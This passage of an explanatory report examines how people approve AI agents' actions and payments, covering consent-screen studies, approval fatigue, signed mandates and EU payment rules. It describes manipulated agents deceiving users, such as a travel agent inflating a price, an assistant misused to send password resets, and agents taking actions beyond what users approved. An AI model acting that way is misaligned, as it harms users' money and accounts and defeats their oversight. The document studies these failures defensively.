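TLS made no difference, because the data left through a connection that worked as intended. Storing only SHA-256(key) for each agent and comparing hashes at login would have helped, because a thief who read the database could not have used the hashes to log in.

Sender-constrained credentials or signed requests would have had the same benefit, since the site would store only public keys. But Wiz could also write to the database, and an attacker with write access might replace an agent's public key with their own. Other agents could notice this only if they had stored the original key somewhere else. If posts were signed, those agents could also detect altered text.

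Outsiders can also misuse an agent's authority without stealing a key. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, recalls that Meta's AI support assistant would send a password reset for any account to whatever email address the person in the chat supplied, another case of the confused deputy problem. Hylak suspects that the language model could choose the account and the email address separately. Neither a signature nor a better login for the assistant would have prevented the misuse. Ordinary code should look up the account from the email address instead of letting the model choose it.

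In Hylak's other example, a user of a personal assistant called Instinct posted in September 2026 that he had told it to ask his sister's assistant for her Netflix code. Secure logins and signatures can't show whether the sister had agreed to share it. Her assistant would have to ask her or check a rule she had set earlier.

Hylak doubts that asking users for permission will work for long, because people who get endless requests end up switching them off. He expects agents to need something like social skills instead, so that they can tell a roommate's agent whether someone has bought dish soap but not what their most embarrassing purchase was. Relying on such skills would suit small favours between friends, but it seems too risky for passwords and payments because it leaves the decision to a language model that the other agent may be trying to manipulate.

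## Studies of whether people understand what they approve

Suppose Ana's bank has a valid mandate for the 400-euro watch, which her phone signed after she touched the fingerprint sensor. Ana insists she thought she was buying a jacket. A signed mandate establishes that a customer authorized a purchase, but not that she would have approved it with full information, as *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out. Researchers studied how people respond to approval screens long before AI agents existed.

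### Phones, licence agreements and login screens

In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched others install apps in a laboratory. Only 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions, and 42% didn't know the list existed, according to slides by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers.

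Two years earlier, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested consent dialogs on 80,000 users of a privacy tool. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely users were to accept it. In 2014 Nicky Robinson and Joseph Bonneau studied the screen where Facebook users let other websites use their accounts, which is similar to an OAuth consent screen. Users generally understood what a site could read from their profile, but not everything it could post there. Ana's permission for the shopping agent to place orders also lets it act for her, so she might misjudge it in the same way.

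These results are dated, because Android has since replaced the list of permissions with prompts that appear when an app needs something. A person installing a free game also has less reason to read carefully than one spending 115 euros.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Most of the recent figures come from coding agents, which ask before they run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but this may only be because they prefer a different plan.

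In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention because they have to approve so much. It may also have another cause, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the figures to justify a new default setting, in which a model reviews most commands instead of the user. That model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.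 Still, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of real problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent acted without approval for each action, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. These reports can't show how often approvals go wrong, because people rarely report the times when nothing goes wrong.

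*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines instead of growing trust. A shopping agent that learned Ana's preferences from her past approvals could therefore mistake her tiredness for a preference.

### Noticing a manipulated agent

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were visible to anyone who read the prompt, but a manipulated agent can make a bad choice look ordinary. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people three tasks each, with agents the researchers had secretly manipulated. In the task closest to Ana's purchase, a travel agent inflated one company's price so that the participant would choose a competitor.

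Afterwards the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes.

| Warning | Participants who noticed something |
|---|---|
| A general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when an answer looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Even with the alert, three-quarters of participants noticed nothing. The study describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall.

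The participants may not have been careless, since in the travel task they would probably have had to look up the price elsewhere to discover that it was wrong. Ana has the same problem with the merchant's false claim that the 90-euro jacket has been discontinued.

### What Ana sees and what her phone signs

Careful reading is also useless if the phone signs something other than what it displays. The principle that rules this out is called *what you see is what you sign*, a phrase that Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen discussed in 1998. Let D be the mandate and R the software that turns it into readable text. Ana's phone should

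show R(D), and after she approves, compute s = Sign(sk, D)

with the same D both times. A wallet that copied AP2's example, in which the agent supplies the screen text separately, would not guarantee this.

R must also be complete. If it leaves out the item's size, Ana signs for a size she hasn't seen. An AP2 mandate identifies the final basket by its hash, and Ana can't tell from a hash what she is buying. Her phone needs the basket itself to check the hash and show her the item, the price and the shop.

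European payment law applies part of this principle under the name *dynamic linking*, in Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). The rule covers payments that need strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and protect the information on the screen against tampering. The payer's approval then produces a code specific to that amount and payee. Changing either invalidates the code, and the provider may accept it only once.

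The introduction to the regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), allows providers to base these codes on digital signatures. For the jacket, Ana's phone could compute

code = Sign(sk, [115 euros, merchant.example, nonce])

This protects her money more than her choice of product, because the jacket isn't in the signed text.

| After Ana approves the 115-euro jacket | Payment code for amount and payee | Signature on the whole basket she saw |
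|---|---|---|
| The price rises to 180 euros | Invalid | Invalid |
| Another shop tries to collect the money | Invalid | Invalid |
| The merchant substitutes a 115-euro handbag | Still valid | Invalid |
| Someone presents the approval twice | Rejected the second time | Accepted, unless the receiver keeps a record |
| It turns out that a false claim hid a 90-euro jacket from her | Still valid | Still valid |

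The rule is harder to apply when Ana signs a limit of 120 euros and leaves, because the exact price isn't known yet. For card payments, the code can instead cover an exact amount that the payer agrees to have blocked. Her bank could block 120 euros for one named shop and later pay the shop 115, but that would tie up her money while she waits. A block for one shop also wouldn't suit a mandate that lets the agent choose between three.

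The regulation has exemptions that an agent could use. Providers may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to 30 euros, until the total or number of these payments reaches a limit. They may also skip it for payments to payees on a list the payer has approved, for later payments in a series of the same amount to the same payee, and for some payments they assess as low-risk. The jacket costs too much for the first exemption, but the shop might be on Ana's list.

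The Council of the EU adopted new payment legislation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0 according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the new regulation will start to apply 18 to 21 months after its official publication, so agents will have to work with the present rule until then.

Experience with that rule suggests that a signature on the right content can protect against some kinds of fraud but not others. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), from the EU's banking regulator and central bank, finds that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for. But criminals increasingly manipulate payers into approving payments themselves, and total fraud rose from 3.5 billion euros in 2023 to 4.2 billion in 2024. A manipulated payer may see the correct amount and payee and be wrong only about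 the reason for paying.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

People may stop reading approval requests if they have to approve everything their agent does, but setting rules in advance requires them to predict what it will try to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these two approaches in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software.

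The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as adding travel insurance to a trip. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

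| | Approve every action | Model filters actions | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approved 12-dollar travel insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved a 25-dollar airport lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then often said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

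It isn't clear why these participants approved more. They saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so the comparison leaves out people who had chosen "never". They may also have felt that their rules already protected them, though Yan did not test this. People in all three groups reported a similar sense of control.

Participants had difficulty predicting future cases. None of the tasks required private data, so a rule of "never" would not have interfered with any of them, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". When later prompted about actions they had said they would never allow, participants approved 24 of 56.

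Yan's experiment doesn't show that AP2's open mandates are worse than approving each purchase. A rule about "spending money" had no amount, shop or expiry date, whereas Ana can sign an open mandate for one jacket at no more than 120 euros. The money was imaginary, and some participants may have wanted the insurance. After the random assignment, Yan recruited extra people for the rules group only. The gap was similar without them, but that left just 16 people who had set rules.

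Many shoppers seem to prefer approving each purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. Approving each purchase seems sensible for something bought occasionally, such as a jacket, because one prompt a month is unlikely to cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts in a session. Limits set in advance make more sense for frequent, cheap purchases such as groceries, where approving every item would soon become a habit.

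### Who writes the summary

A better screen might help people who do read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke an instruction the user had given earlier. In one example, the user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, a file that looks harmless but contains the raw invoices.

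| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. After statistical adjustment, the summary itself reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either screen. People might also pay less attention in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests would be forbidden.

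The agent did not write these summaries. In the design that Hossain and colleagues propose, a separate monitor records what the agent does and which files it used to make other files. The monitor does not use the agent's own account, for the same reason that AP2 uses a trusted surface. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave no clear result for six. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, so the study doesn't show whether people would catch a wrong one, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a mistake stated confidently could mislead them.

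The code that compares Ana's draft mandate with her stated limit could also write the summary: "You set a limit of 120 euros. This mandate allows 180."

### Limits that work without careful reading

Defenders of limited approvals can reply that a limit protects even people who don't read it. If Ana carelessly gives an agent general permission to place orders, a manipulated agent could keep buying until somebody stops it. If she carelessly signs a mandate for one purchase of up to 120 euros within a week, she can lose at most

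120 euros × 1 payment = 120 euros,

provided that her credential provider refuses a second payment.

A study of coding agents gives this argument some support. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called ConLeash with 16 people. Only three said they normally read permission prompts carefully, and 13 had used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. ConLeash offers narrower standing permissions, such as access to a single folder, and asks again when the agent goes beyond them. Participants chose a standing permission in 13.3% of their decisions with the ordinary buttons and 46.3% with ConLeash, where every such permission was limited.

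Li, Khabra and colleagues also replayed 50 real coding sessions and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, while an ordinary "Always Allow" would have caught none. The comparison somewhat favours ConLeash, because they used their own definition of a limit to count the 291 actions.

When ConLeash detects such an action, it usually sends another prompt to the same person, who may not read that one either. A payment mandate can be stricter, because the credential provider refuses to approve a 400-euro watch. Automatic blocking also did well in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues. For one agent, it cut runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100.

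A manipulated agent may still draft a bad limit. To prevent this, an approval screen could make Ana type the maximum herself, or her bank could set a ceiling for all purchases by agents.

A short default expiry date also limits a permission when the user hasn't read the request carefully. ConLeash doesn't yet support permissions such as "allow for today", and no published user study seems to have tested whether people notice expiry dates or would choose sensible ones.
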